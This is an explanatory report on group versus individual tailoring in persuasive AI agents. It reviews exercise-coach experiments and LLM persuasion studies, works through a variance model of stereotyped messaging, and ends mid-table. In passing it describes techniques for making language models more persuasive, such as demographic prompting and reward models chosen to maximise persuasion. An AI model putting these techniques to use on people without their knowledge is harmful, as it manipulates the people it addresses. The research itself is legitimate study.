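# Persuasive AI agents adapted to cultural and demographic groups

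## What it means to adapt a persuasive agent to a group

A persuasive agent is software that talks or writes to people to change an attitude or a behaviour. Its designers can write one version for everybody or adapt it to the people it addresses. *Argumentation is More Important than Appearance for Designing Culturally Tailored Virtual Agents* (Murali, Shamekhi et al., 2020) describes an animated exercise coach adapted in this way. The American coach, Angela, appealed to the user's own wellbeing, saying that "exercise can improve your mood and can help you look better". The Indian coach, Raveena, appealed to the care of relatives, telling users that being healthier would give them "better opportunities to take care of family going forward".

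Raveena's line is based on a belief about Indians in general, not on whether a particular user has children or gets on with them. This is an example of group tailoring, which means giving all members of a cultural or demographic group the same adapted version. Individual tailoring means adapting to one person using data about that person, such as answers, past behaviour or earlier conversations. This data, whether stored or inferred, makes up an individual profile. A generic message is written for everyone, using no information about the reader. A mismatched message is tailored to a group the reader does not belong to.

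If an agent would start out the same way with any two people who have the same labels, it is tailored to a group, however narrow, rather than to an individual.

### How much the agent knows about its reader

It helps to think of a ladder of information:

| What the agent has | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | An appeal to anyone who reads it | Generic message |
| One label | "Indian" | Group tailoring |
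| A cell of several labels | Older, female, religious | Group tailoring |
| One person's answers or history | Someone's own reasons for an opinion | Individual tailoring |

Many studies that describe their messages as personalised tailor them to groups defined by a combination of labels. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) asked American adults for their age, gender, politics and religiosity and sorted them into 24 clusters (three age bands, two genders, left or right, religious or not). Human writers and a large language model each wrote two donation appeals per cluster for each of six charities. Participants had rated their politics and religiosity on six-point scales, but the sorting reduced each scale to two values, so a mild conservative and a fierce one who matched on the other labels saw appeals from the same small pool. Caffier and colleagues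 call these appeals "personalized", but under the definitions above they are group-tailored, with rather small groups.

The same goes for a much-cited debating experiment. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had people debate either another human or GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, and gave some of these opponents sociodemographic data about the person they faced. The abstract speaks of "individual attributes". EPFL's *AI’s new power of persuasion* lists them: age, gender, ethnicity, education level, employment status and political affiliation. Robert West, one of the researchers, calls this a "scant amount of information" there. Six labels do cut a population finely. If each had only three values there would be 3⁶ = 729 cells, and EPFL puts the number of participants at 820, so on average a cell would hold about one of them.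 Still, two people who matched on all six would have given GPT-4 the same starting information. (GPT-4 also read what its opponent wrote from round to round, which is information about one person. It did so without the labels as well, so the comparison between the two conditions isolates what the labels add.)

Writing on this subject often blurs the difference between adapting to a group and adapting to an individual. Gizmodo's *AI Gets Really Good at Debating When It Knows Who You Are* quotes Salvi and colleagues defining microtargeting as "the tailoring of messages to an individual or a group", which covers every level of adaptation above the lowest. Oxford Internet Institute's *Does political microtargeting with large language models offer persuasive returns?* refers to messages for "specific individuals", but thousands of people fit each of its examples: a 28-year-old non-religious liberal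 woman with a college degree and a 61-year-old religious conservative man who only finished high school.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides a clear example of individual tailoring. Before the conversation, each participant rated an opinion from 0 to 100 and wrote the reasons for the rating. In one version of the experiment, the researchers added both to the model's instructions, so two neighbours of the same age, sex and party would face different opening arguments if their reasons differed. *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026) moves further from group labels by adapting to the person's physiological signals.

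Other designs are harder to classify. The participant profile in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) includes a free-text answer about a value that matters to the participant, which no group label supplies. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked people for their line of work or study and their hobbies, and had an assistant explain a flood-barrier budget in terms drawn from their answers. Each person supplied the data, yet two nurses who both like chess would get much the same explanation. Yazan and colleagues also observe that most studies tell the model to tailor to "the user's opinion or sociodemographics", which are different levels of adaptation.

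Summaries of the field also group different kinds of personalisation together. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) records personalisation for each study as yes or no. An average over the "yes" studies cannot show whether adapting to a label like "Indian" makes an agent more persuasive, because the average effect may be due to studies that used people's own written reasons.

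### Targeting and tailoring

Health communication had separate terms for adapting messages to groups and to individuals before language models existed. Campaign planners use audience segmentation to divide a mixed population into more uniform parts, then address each part. *The Role of Culture in Health Communication* (Kreuter and McClure, 2004) describes targeted communication as a single approach, possibly with many components, for all members of a segment. It bases the distinction between targeting and tailoring on a 2000 editorial by Matthew Kreuter and Celette Skinner, *Tailoring: What's in a name?*. Tailoring starts from an assessment of one person, and *Understanding tailoring in communicating about health*, by Hawkins, Kreuter and colleagues, defines it as making communications "individualized for their receivers".

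Computing papers borrowed the term "tailoring" but often dropped Kreuter and Skinner's distinction between tailoring to an individual and targeting a group. Murali and colleagues define tailored messages as ones adapted to an individual, but build one coach for Indians and one for Americans. In *Conversational agents*, a review of 23 studies of culturally informed design, Monteiro and Salgado (2023) write of tailoring conversations to "specific communities". Health writers sometimes blur the distinction too. In *Improving behavioural interventions in healthcare to address the needs of disadvantaged groups*, Gkiouleka, Harasgama and colleagues (2026) use "tailored" for programmes that suit a group's language and culture. This report uses "group tailoring" for what Kreuter and Skinner would have called targeting.

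Cultural content usually comes with group tailoring, but it can also be tailored to individuals. Kreuter and McClure describe a trial that measured four cultural values in each of 1,227 African-American women from urban public health centres: spirituality, collectivism, racial pride and time orientation. Some of the women then got health magazines written around their own scores, so the cultural material varied from woman to woman even though all of them belonged to one demographic group. *Cultural tailoring for mammography and fruit and vegetable intake*, which reports the trial, says that others got magazines based on behavioural measures, magazines based on both kinds of measure, or usual care. The women responded about equally well to all three kinds of magazine, except that those who got only the cultural kind remembered less after one month. That difference had disappeared by six months.

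Whether it is worth measuring each person depends on how well one version fits most of the group. *Examining the boundaries of tailoring* (2001) simulated mammography messages to estimate what individual tailoring adds to targeting, but left open whether a targeted message that mostly fits would change behaviour as well as a tailored one.

In *Personalization of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Rossi and colleagues (2024) formalize the assumption behind group versions. They distinguish adapting to a user, to a "persona" (a set of users with shared traits) and to the public at large. Let $P_u$ be the preferences of user $u$ and $P_s$ the preferences ascribed to persona $s$. Their definition requires every preference in $P_s$ to belong also to $P_u$, for every user in the persona. This is hard to satisfy because real groups vary a good deal internally. One Indian user who does not care about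 family duty violates the condition for Raveena's line. Personas are still practical because they work for new users about whom the system has no history. Zhang and colleagues suggest starting with a persona and moving to the individual as data accumulate.

### Surface and deep adaptation

Designers also must decide which parts of the agent to change. Ken Resnicow and colleagues proposed the usual distinction, between surface and deep structure, in *Cultural sensitivity in public health* (1999). Surface structure means matching materials to a group's observable traits by using familiar people, places, language, music, food and clothing. Deep structure means working with the cultural, social, historical, environmental and psychological forces that shape the behaviour in question. They expected surface changes to make people more willing to accept a message, and deep changes to make it matter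 to them. For an agent, surface adaptation changes its looks, name and language, while deep adaptation changes the values and reasons its arguments appeal to.

Kreuter, Lukwago and colleagues (2003), in *Achieving cultural appropriateness in health promotion programs*, offer a finer list, with five strategies for reaching a cultural group:

- Peripheral strategies change the packaging: colours, fonts and pictures, or an animated agent's face and the room behind it.
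- Evidential strategies present facts about the group's own risk, such as the number of African Americans who will get colorectal cancer this year.
- Linguistic strategies use the group's main or native language.
- Constituent-involving strategies bring members of the group into making or delivering the programme. In one exercise programme that *Physical activity interventions for Asian Americans in cancer prevention and control* describes, the organisers trained peer educators from Filipino-American organisations.
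- Sociocultural strategies set the health advice among the group's values and habits, as Raveena's appeal to family does.

Constituent involvement is more about who makes an agent than what the agent tells the user, and Kreuter and McClure leave it out of their list of strategies that directly affect the format and content of messages.

The two schemes do not correspond exactly, and language is especially hard to place. Resnicow and colleagues count it as surface adaptation. *Effects of behavioural interventions for preventing obesity in young children*, a review that scores programmes for cultural adaptation, gives one point each to peripheral and evidential strategies, two each to constituent involvement and sociocultural content, and up to four to translation. Kreuter and McClure would probably object to that weighting, since they warn that translation alone can give people access to a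 programme that still does not suit them. The same strategy can also be either surface or deep. Among nutrition programmes for Indigenous peoples, *Cultural adaptation of health interventions including a nutrition component in Indigenous peoples* counts 20 that involved the community superficially, for instance by asking for feedback, and 31 that trained respected community members to deliver the programme.

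Kreuter and McClure describe an older video experiment that illustrates the difference. Kalichman and Coley showed 100 Black women in a Milwaukee clinic one of three films about HIV testing. The first had an African-American man as narrator, and the second had an African-American woman reading the same words. The third kept the female narrator and added losses that mattered in the viewers' lives, such as that going untested "puts your family at risk of losing you to the disease". Among women who said after the film that they intended to take a test, 63% of those who saw the third film did so within two weeks, compared with 23% for the second and none for the first. These percentages are imprecise because each is based on only part of a group of roughly 33 women. The design is more useful than the numbers because it changes the narrator and the argument separately.

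Persuasive agents usually combine the two layers. *The Impact of Linguistic and Cultural Congruity on Persuasion by Conversational Agents* (Yin, Bickmore and Cortés, 2010) describes an Anglo-American coach named Katherine and a Latina coach named Catalina, each with her own looks, household and entrance music. Katherine talked about switching majors at university, and Catalina talked about visiting her mother. The camera showed Catalina close up more often because earlier research had found that Latinos stand nearer to friends and family. When a user complained of having no time, both coaches suggested half an hour a day, but Katherine proposed getting off the bus a stop early, while Catalina proposed exercising with family or friends. Either coach could speak English or Spanish, so that the study could vary language separately from cultural congruity, the degree to which an agent's apparent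 culture matches the user's.

Designers can also change an agent's accent, dialect or degree of politeness, including forms of address such as the Spanish *tú* and *usted*. Monteiro and Salgado found that designers have mostly changed the agent's looks. Their review cites one team that thinks a single cue is enough to make an agent seem foreign, and another that thinks changing appearance alone is too simple. Both may be right, since it is easier to make an agent seem to come from a place than to give it arguments that suit the people who live there.

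### Hofstede's dimensions

A designer who writes for a group needs some account of what the group values. Many take it from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who compared the answers of IBM employees across dozens of countries and scored each country on four scales: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), uncertainty avoidance, masculinity versus femininity, and individualism versus collectivism. He later added long-term orientation and indulgence. People in individualist countries are expected to look after themselves and their closest relatives, while people in collectivist countries belong to larger groups, such as the extended family, that protect them in return for loyalty.

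Murali and colleagues used this last scale to decide what their exercise coaches would say. India counts as more collectivist than the United States, so the Indian coach talks about family, friends and exercising in groups, and the American coach talks about personal health and quality of life. This method depends on three conditions, any of which can fail. The country score has to describe the users, who in this case were born in India and had moved to the United States at 16 or older. The value has to be relevant to exercise. And the writer has to express it without caricature.

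Monteiro and Salgado note that Hofstede is among the best-known and most cited authors on culture in human-computer interaction research, but they choose not to use Hofstede's model. They object that ready-made scales do not help a designer discover what matters in a particular setting. They prefer the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's view of culture as shared meanings that people use to interpret their experience. Kreuter and McClure make a related complaint about health research, which they say tends to treat culture as a fixed category and to use race or ethnicity as a proxy for it.

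### How group knowledge enters the system

The oldest method is to write the script by hand. Yin and colleagues wrote all their dialogue in English, then had a bilingual assistant translate it into Spanish and a native speaker check the translation. With this method, every claim about the group is written down, so a member of that group can read it and object.

A designer can adapt a language model's messages to a group by adding one sentence to the prompt (the text instructions that the model receives). Caffier and colleagues gave the model and their human writers the same task, with one addition for the tailored posts: "Tailor the tone, language, and message to resonate with this audience", followed by the labels. Cultural prompting is the version of this technique in which the prompt names a culture and asks for a response that suits it. Prompting takes almost no effort, but the designer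 no longer states what older religious women are supposed to care about, and the model fills that in from associations it picked up in training. The wording can also change each time the model runs, so giving everyone in the group "the same version" now means using the same instruction, though the sentences may differ.

Retrieval gives the designer more say. The system searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the conversation and adds them to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues write the individual case as

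$$\hat{y} = M(\phi_p(x, A(\phi_q(x), D_u, k)))$$

where $x$ is what the user typed, $\phi_q$ turns it into a search query, $A$ fetches material from the user's data $D_u$ (with $k$ as an optional setting), $\phi_p$ combines that material with $x$ into a prompt, and the model $M$ produces the text $\hat{y}$. For group tailoring one replaces $D_u$ with a collection that is the same for every member, such as local recipes or dialogues that community members have approved.

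The last method, fine-tuning, changes the model itself by training it further on selected examples. Hackenburg and colleagues did this with conversations that included participants' attitudes and nine demographic and political facts about them. They also trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of at least twelve candidate replies would persuade the person most, and sent that reply. Their data described individuals, but the same method can use examples chosen for a group. Fine-tuning needs far more data than prompting does, and it leaves no script for a member of the group to read beforehand.

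## How much a group label says about a person

Raveena's appeal to family will suit some Indian users and not others. The number it suits depends on how much the average Indian differs from the average American and how much Indians differ from each other (the within-group variance). A simple model shows why both matter, and survey researchers have measured both.

### Averages and deviations

Imagine that messages vary along a single line, with appeals to the reader's own benefit at one end and appeals to family duty at the other. Everyone has a preferred point on the line. For person $i$ in group $g$, write

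$$x_i = \mu_g + d_i$$

where $\mu_g$ is the group's average preference and $d_i$ is how far this person departs from it. If the agent uses style $s$, call the squared distance $(s - x_i)^2$ the mismatch, so that one bad miss counts for more than several near ones. The average mismatch over all members of the group is then

$$W + (s - \mu_g)^2$$

with $W$ for the within-group variance. A designer who knows only the label can bring the second term down to zero by aiming at the group's average. $W$ stays the same whatever the designer does.

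In an invented example, two groups of equal size have preferences with a total variance of 100, of which 20 lies between the groups and 80 within them. Each group's average is then about 4.5 units from the overall average (the square root of 20), and the two group averages are about 8.9 units apart. If mismatch is the average squared distance between a message and people's preferences, a generic message aimed at the overall average has a mismatch of 80 + 20 = 100. A message in the right group's style has a mismatch of 80, and one in the other group's style has a mismatch of 80 + 80 = 160. Compared with the generic message, a wrong label therefore adds 60 to the mismatch, three times the 20 that a right label removes.

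This asymmetry matters when the agent has to guess the label from a name, an accent or a postcode. If the guess is right with probability $p$, the expected mismatch is $80p + 160(1-p)$, which is below the generic message's 100 only when $p$ is above 75%. With two equal groups, this threshold is the same however far apart the groups are, because a wrong guess always adds three times as much mismatch as a right one removes. With $k$ equal groups, and wrong guesses spread evenly over the others, the threshold is $(k+1)/2k$, which falls towards 50% as $k$ grows.

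A designer who is unsure of a person's group can also adapt the style only partially. With two groups, the best style lies a fraction $2p - 1$ of the distance from the overall average to the guessed group's average, where $p$ is the probability that the guess is right. At 75% confidence, the best style is halfway, and the mismatch is 95.

These are averages, and a message matched to the right label still suits many people badly. If preferences within each group follow a normal distribution, about 31% of each group lie nearer the other group's average than their own, so the other group's message would suit them better. About 40% lie nearer the overall average than their own group's, so a generic message would suit them better than the one written for their group, even when the agent has their label right and the designer has measured the group's average perfectly.

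Designers rarely know the average that well. If a designer has the direction right but places the group twice as far from the overall average as it really is, the mismatch is 80 + 20 = 100, the same as for the generic message. At three times the real distance it is 160, as bad as addressing the wrong group. An exaggerated stereotype can therefore do worse than no tailoring, even when it has some truth in it. Small samples also introduce error. An average taken from four randomly chosen members has an expected squared error of 80/4 = 20, which again raises the expected mismatch to 100.

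### What a few observations add

Individual tailoring begins when the agent learns something about $d_i$. Say it gets one noisy observation of the person's preference, such as the answer to a question, and that the noise has a variance of 80, as large as the spread within the group. The best estimate is a weighted average of the starting guess and the observation. After $n$ observations the remaining mismatch is

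$$\frac{1}{\frac{1}{V} + \frac{n}{80}}$$

where $V$ is the mismatch at the start: 80 for an agent that knows the label and 100 for one that does not.

| Observations of the person | Mismatch with the label | Mismatch without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 100 |
| 1 | 40 | 44.4 |
| 2 | 26.7 | 28.6 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 13.8 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 7.4 |

One noisy answer from a person predicts their preferences much better than a group label alone, leaving an error variance of 44.4 rather than 80. The noise variance would have to reach 400, four times the total variance in preferences, before one answer was no more informative than the label. After ten answers, the label adds almost nothing.

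The example attributes half the variance of a single answer within a group to the person and half to noise, and there is some support for this split. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* reports on 10,860 people who answered the same questions about their values repeatedly over eleven years. Depending on the value, stable differences between people accounted for 45% to 59% of the variance, and the rest was change within the same person from one survey to another. Some of that was presumably real change rather than noise, so an individual profile should give old observations less weight than new ones.

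The arithmetic also fits Zhang and colleagues' advice to start with a persona and rely more on the individual's own data as they accumulate. In the example, the best estimate gives the group average a weight of $1/(n+1)$ after $n$ observations, so the weight is 1 at the first message, 1/2 after one observation, and 1/11 after ten.

A message in exactly the style someone likes can still fail to persuade them because its argument is weak or because they have already decided. Small mismatches may make no difference, in which case the gap between 80 and 100 would not affect anyone's behaviour. Some readers also resent a message that is plainly aimed at their group. The model gives an upper limit on how much a label can help fit a message to a person. Only experiments that include mismatched messages can measure how much a bad fit reduces persuasion.

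### How much countries differ in their values

The 20% share between groups is near the top of the range measured for real countries. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) pooled 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework or compatible questionnaires. It found that 16% to 21% of the variance in values lay between countries and the rest lay within them. *Do people from the same country operate the same at work?* (2016), a blog post about the research, gives 16.6% for individualism, the scale used for the two exercise coaches, and 20.8% for power distance.

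Each data point behind these percentages is the average of a whole sample, such as a class of students or a firm's managers, rather than one person's score. Averaging removes most of the differences between the people in a sample, so the variance within countries here is mostly variance between samples. Country accounts for a smaller share of the variance when individuals are compared. Taras and colleagues cite Hofstede's own estimate that country accounted for 4.2% of the variance in survey responses, and a later reanalysis of his data by Gerhart and Fang that put it at 1% to 7%. Those figures are probably too low, because answers to single survey questions are noisy and the noise counts as variation within the country.

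Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three datasets, each with a different measure of values: students and teachers in 67 countries (41,968 people), representative samples from 19 European countries (42,359) and representative samples from 62 countries (84,887). They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. Only conformity values seemed likely to be shared within a culture. Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, report that country explains on average 2% to 12% of the variance in individuals' values.

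This can also be expressed as the overlap between two groups' answers. *A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) used World Values Survey data from 86,272 people in 60 countries to compare pairs of groups on 22 measures of values, trust and moral attitudes. The table gives the average overlap for each kind of label and the lowest overlap reported for any pair of groups.

| Label | Average overlap | Lowest overlap, and its topic |
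|---|---|---|
| Country | 84% | 6%, sexual and personal morality |
| Religious denomination | 91% | 66%, acceptance of violence |
| Income | 96% | 79%, left–right politics |
| Education | 96% | 74%, sexual and personal morality |
| Age | 96% | 65%, wanting an exciting life |
| Sex | 97% | 90%, wanting an exciting life |

For a typical pair of countries and a typical value, the group label is of very little use. The two groups in the worked example overlap by only 62% because their averages are a full within-group standard deviation apart, whereas the average gap between two countries in the survey was 0.39 standard deviations. With a gap of 0.39, the difference between two equal-sized groups accounts for only about 4% of the total variance. Rerunning the example with this gap gives a mismatch of 96 for the right group's style, 100 for the generic message and 111 for the wrong group's style,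 and 42% of each group are closer to the other group's average than to their own.

But in the table's last column, Pakistani and Dutch answers about matters like abortion and homosexuality barely overlap, and a designer of sexual health messages would be foolish to ignore that. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, sorted 243 survey questions by topic to find where such differences lie. Country accounted for 31% of the variance in answers about sexuality and 26% in answers about religion, compared with 9% for science and technology. The importance people attach to family hardly varied between countries.

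That last result complicates the case for Raveena. If Indians and Americans care about their families to much the same degree, their values don't justify the difference between the two coaches. The difference could still be justified, because people attach different behaviour to the same value.

Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, most of them students, to list situations in which a given value mattered. The examples differed between countries in several meaningful ways. British participants, for instance, associated protecting the environment with recycling. The researchers then gave 677 people examples from all three countries and asked which value each one illustrated. Participants could match examples to values even when the examples came only from abroad.

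This suggests that a designer could keep the same value and change the example. Katherine and Catalina did something like this in their advice to busy users, though their designers also changed much else. Deep adaptation may therefore not require appealing to different values. Examples are also an imperfect guide, because people within each country gave very different ones.

### Which label to use

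Other labels may work better than country, and Taras and colleagues tested many. Occupation, divided into just seven categories, did better than country for power distance and individualism. Several measures of a society's economic and political conditions also did better for various values. When they used a statistical procedure to form the groups, four were enough for individualism. These groups followed wealth rather than borders, with poorer people more collectivist and richer people more individualist. The researchers suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may have work values closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away.

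In the World Values Survey comparison, by contrast, countries overlapped less than income or education groups did. Differences in study design explain at least part of this conflict. Taras and colleagues compared sample averages, which makes any label that separates whole samples (all managers, all students) look stronger than it would among individuals. The survey recorded income relative to other people in the same country, so its income groups could not reflect the gap between rich and poor countries. An agent addresses one person at a time, so the survey's individual answers are the better guide for it.

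Both studies found that age and sex are poor indicators of a person's values. Yet these are the labels designers most often have. Caffier and colleagues used both, as did Salvi and colleagues in their debating experiment.

Adding more labels helps. If six unrelated labels each accounted for 3% of the variance and their effects added up, together they would account for 18%, about the same as in the worked example. But each combination of labels describes fewer people, and the designer has to know the average preference of, say, older religious women on the left with college degrees, which hardly anyone has measured. A language model will produce an estimate, but it may be exaggerated enough to cancel the gain.

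### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is inferring what one person is like from the average of that person's group. The standard reference is the sociologist W. S. Robinson's 1950 article, *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*. Across individuals in the United States, being native-born correlated weakly with being able to read (0.118). Across states, the percentage of people who were native-born correlated negatively with the percentage who were literate (−0.526), because immigrants had tended to settle in states where literacy was high. Anyone who had only the state figures would have wrongly concluded that immigrants were more likely than natives to be able to read.

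Designers can make the same mistake with national culture scores. Even if family appeals work better in countries with higher average collectivism, they may not work better on the more collectivist users within India. The national pattern might come from something else that differs between countries, such as how many people live with their parents. According to Taras and colleagues, Hofstede answered critics by stressing that the model suits only comparisons between nations. That excludes using it to decide how an exercise coach should speak to an individual user.

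*Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) goes further and calls it invalid and misleading to describe individuals, organisations or consumer segments on the basis of national culture. That is too strong if it rules out using an average as a guess. In the worked example, the right group's style beats the generic one, 80 to 100, and an agent that knows only the label would be wrong to ignore it. The fallacy is treating the guess as knowledge about the person, for example by keeping it after the user says something that contradicts it.

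The warning about segments is harder to answer. A national average may differ from the average of the agent's users. Raveena's users, for instance, had all left India, and emigrants are not a random sample of a country's population.

### Asking people what would persuade them

People's values are indirect evidence of what persuades them. A more direct method is to describe persuasive strategies to people in different countries and ask which would persuade them. The strategies often come from psychologist Robert Cialdini's list, which includes appeals to authority, scarcity, liking and what other people are doing. In fitness apps, the strategies are features such as competition with other users, rewards or tracking one's own progress.

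In *Designing Culture-Tailored Persuasive Technology to Promote Physical Activity*, Oyibo (2020) used comparative studies to design BEN'FIT, an app that encourages exercise at home without equipment and comes in a personal and a social version. Canada and the United States represented individualist culture, and Nigeria represented collectivist culture. After a field test, Oyibo concluded that the two cultures "fundamentally differ in their motivational mechanism of behavior change".

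Nigeria is the only collectivist country in this comparison, and it differs from Canada and the United States in wealth, climate and much else besides collectivism. If individualism follows wealth, a prosperous lawyer in Lagos may respond more like one in Toronto. Nigeria is also not an obvious cultural unit. Britain created it in 1914 by merging two colonies, and Taras and colleagues cite it as a place where tribal histories often outweigh national institutions. Oyibo, Rita Orji and collaborators have also studied how susceptibility to persuasive strategies varies with age, gender, personality and cognitive ability, each of which would divide the same users differently.

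Self-reports of susceptibility to persuasion can be misleading. Respondents have to predict their reaction to a strategy from a description, and someone who denies being influenced by a countdown clock may still buy before it runs out. People in some countries also agree more readily with any questionnaire statement, which makes them look more susceptible to everything. And people tend to judge themselves against their neighbours, so a competitive person in a very competitive place may report being average. Fischer and Schwartz checked for the last two effects and ruled them out as explanations for their results, but their data concerned values, and the effects could still distort answers about persuasion.

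Even honest and accurate answers can mislead a designer who compares groups on each feature rather than features within each group. Suppose Nigerians rate social features at 5.5 out of 7 and personal features at 5.0, while Canadians rate them at 4.5 and 4.0. The countries differ by a full point on both, but a designer would still give everyone the social version because both groups prefer it by the same margin. Tailoring helps only when the order of preference differs between groups, and a designer has to try both versions in both countries to find that out.

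Few studies separate this kind of difference from the others, but *Little Between-Region and Between-Country Variance When People Form Impressions of Others* does so for judgements of people. Raters in many countries judged other people on 13 traits. Differences in how generous raters were overall accounted for 29.1% of the variance. Individual raters' particular reactions to particular people accounted for 15.6%, and countries' particular reactions to particular people for 0.6%. The last two figures matter for choosing an agent's looks, because they correspond to picking a character to suit one person and picking one to suit a country. Nobody was trying to persuade the raters, so the figures may not carry over to persuasion. But the individual figure is 26 times the country figure, so it could be much smaller for persuasion and still be the larger of the two.

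### What each kind of tailoring demands

Group tailoring needs one fact about the reader and works from the first message, when an individually tailored agent may have no information about them. The group label becomes less useful as the agent learns more about the reader. In the worked example, the label reduces the mismatch by 20 at the first message, by 4.4 after one observation and by about 0.1 after ten. A leaflet or an advert may reach each reader only once, so the label keeps its full benefit. An exercise coach that talks to the same person every day has little use for the label after the first week or two, if it learns from what the person tells it.

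Group tailoring is inaccurate for everyone who differs from the group's average, and the same people are affected each time. For example, a member whose preference lies two standard deviations from the group's average, in the direction of the other group, has a mismatch of 320 with the group's style, compared with 180 for the generic message. About one member in 44 is at least this far from the average in that direction. Sending them more messages in the same style does not reduce the mismatch.

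Starting from a group label improves an agent's fit to people who resemble their group, but it slows individual tailoring for people who don't. For someone unlike their group, the expected mismatch after one observation is 100 if the agent started from the label and 60 if it did not. After ten observations the figures are about 9 and 8, so individual tailoring eventually fits such a person either way.

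Individual tailoring has drawbacks that the model leaves out. The person has to answer the questions, or the agent has to infer the answers from their behavior, perhaps without telling them. The system then holds a profile that could be leaked or used for another purpose. A label like "Indian" can be sensitive too, but it reveals much less than a person's written account of why they hold a political opinion, which Hackenburg and colleagues gave their model.

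Outsiders can also inspect group tailoring much more easily than individual tailoring. The language model in Caffier and colleagues' experiment wrote 288 tailored appeals. One person could read them all in a day and count how often the appeals to religious people mention God. Members of a group can compare the appeals they received and will find that they are identical. If a model instead writes a new appeal for each reader, anyone with access to the system can enter the same group label and collect as many samples as they like.

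When messages are tailored to individuals, two users who compare notes can see that their messages differ, but they can't tell whether either message is unusual. A researcher who wants to reproduce a message needs the person's profile as well as the prompt. No one outside the company sees a message except the person it is meant to persuade, unless the law requires the company to keep the conversations and hand them over.

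## Laboratory experiments with animated agents made for one culture

Developers of animated agents have run small experiments in which some people meet an agent made for another culture. They write every line in advance, so they can change an agent's face and keep its words, or the other way round. Separating the two is much harder with a language model that writes new sentences each time.

### Two coaches and two languages

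Yin and colleagues tested the coaches Katherine and Catalina on 43 people fluent in English and Spanish. About two thirds were Latinos born in Spanish-speaking Latin America, and the rest were Anglo-Americans who had spent at least two months there. Each person talked to one coach, who was from either their own culture or the other one and spoke either their first or second language.

Before and after the conversation, participants ranked ten statements about regular exercise by importance. The top statement scored 10 and the bottom one scored 1. The coach argued that some statements mattered (exercise reduces stress, for example) and that others did not (exercise takes time), and she left the rest alone. If $F$ is the total score of the statements she argued for and $A$ the total of those she argued against, then

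$$\text{persuasion} = (F - A)_{\text{after}} - (F - A)_{\text{before}}$$

Someone who raises their rating of the statement about stress from 5 to 8 and lowers their rating of the one about time from 8 to 5 has a persuasion score of 6. *Persuading Users through Counseling Dialogue with a Conversational Agent*, by Schulman and Bickmore, used a similar procedure and varied whether the agent had a body and whether it made small talk. Attitudes to exercise improved in that experiment, which did not include culture as a variable.

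A ranking is harder to fake out of politeness than an answer to "did she convince you?". But one statement can rise only if another falls, so the score doesn't measure whether someone thinks better of exercise overall. The score also can't rise much for people who already put the benefits at the top, and 65% of the participants had been exercising regularly for more than six months.

Yin and colleagues expected the coach's culture to matter more to some people than to others. They based this on Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, which describes two routes to persuasion. People on the central route think hard about the arguments, while people on the peripheral route go by cues such as whether the speaker seems expert or resembles them. People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition, take the central route more often. A shared culture is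 a peripheral cue, so it should help most with people who score low on this trait and make little difference to high scorers.

The researchers split the sample at the median score. Low scorers trusted the coach from their own culture more and moved further towards her ranking, while high scorers trusted the coach from the other culture more and moved further after talking to her. The interaction between score and cultural match was significant for both persuasion (p = 0.024) and trust (p = 0.039). The researchers report no overall advantage for a matching coach.

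The theory predicts the result for low scorers but not the reversal. It explains why thoughtful people might ignore where the coach comes from, but not why they would prefer an outsider. Yin and colleagues suggest that feeling engaged with a speaker can make people harder to persuade on topics that need careful thought. They proposed this after seeing the data, and they only presumed that a matching coach was more engaging. They also looked for evidence that trust made the matching coach persuasive and found none.

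The reversal is even harder to interpret because the two coaches, Catalina and Katherine, differed in their arguments as well as their looks and manner. If appeals to family were better arguments for Latinos, the people who think hardest about arguments should have responded well to them. Perhaps the arguments did not suit these participants, or perhaps something else about Catalina put them off.

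The median split also puts two people with nearly the same score in opposite groups if the median falls between them, and it ignores all differences within each half. Dividing participants by language, culture and need for cognition leaves about five people in each of eight cells. The analysis tests seven effects on each of two outcomes. If the 14 tests were independent and none of the effects were real, there would be a 51% chance of at least one significant result. The introduction names need for cognition as a trait of interest, so the researchers probably did not pick it from a long list afterwards, though they also measured acculturation and participants' willingness to mix with the other group.

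If the interaction is real, it complicates tailoring by group. A designer who gives Catalina to every Latino user would get better results with one half of them and worse results with the other. To avoid the loss, the designer would have to know each user's need for cognition, which is information about the individual rather than the group.

Language had no effect on persuasion. Everyone rated their own command of both languages at 5 or more out of 7, so the experiment didn't test this effect on people who struggle with English. Participants did rate the coaches as more American when they spoke English and more Latina when they spoke Spanish, whichever character was speaking. One Latino participant said of the English-speaking Catalina, "I'd say she's more Americanized". If seeming to share the user's culture were persuasive in itself, the choice of language should have affected persuasion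 too, though 43 people are too few to rule out a small effect.

In interviews, several participants identified Catalina as Caribbean. One found her "very Caribbean, South American" and added that "we are a little more reserved". Yin and colleagues concluded that designers should not treat Latinos as having a single culture. They had chosen the character after 11 Latino and 8 Anglo-American students ranked six candidates, so consulting a few Latino students had not prevented this mismatch.

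### Appearance against argument

Murali and colleagues separately varied two of the features combined in Catalina, looks and arguments. Angela and Raveena each talked about personal wellbeing in one version and about looking after relatives in another. Each character's accent matched her looks. Forty Indian-born adults, with an average age of 25, each talked to one of the four versions for 20 minutes.

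| Outcome | Versions that did best | p | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-efficacy (confidence in being able to exercise) | Looks and arguments from the same culture, either one | < 0.001 | 51% |
| Decisional balance (how the pros of exercise weigh against the cons) | Indian looks with Indian arguments | 0.045 | 11% |
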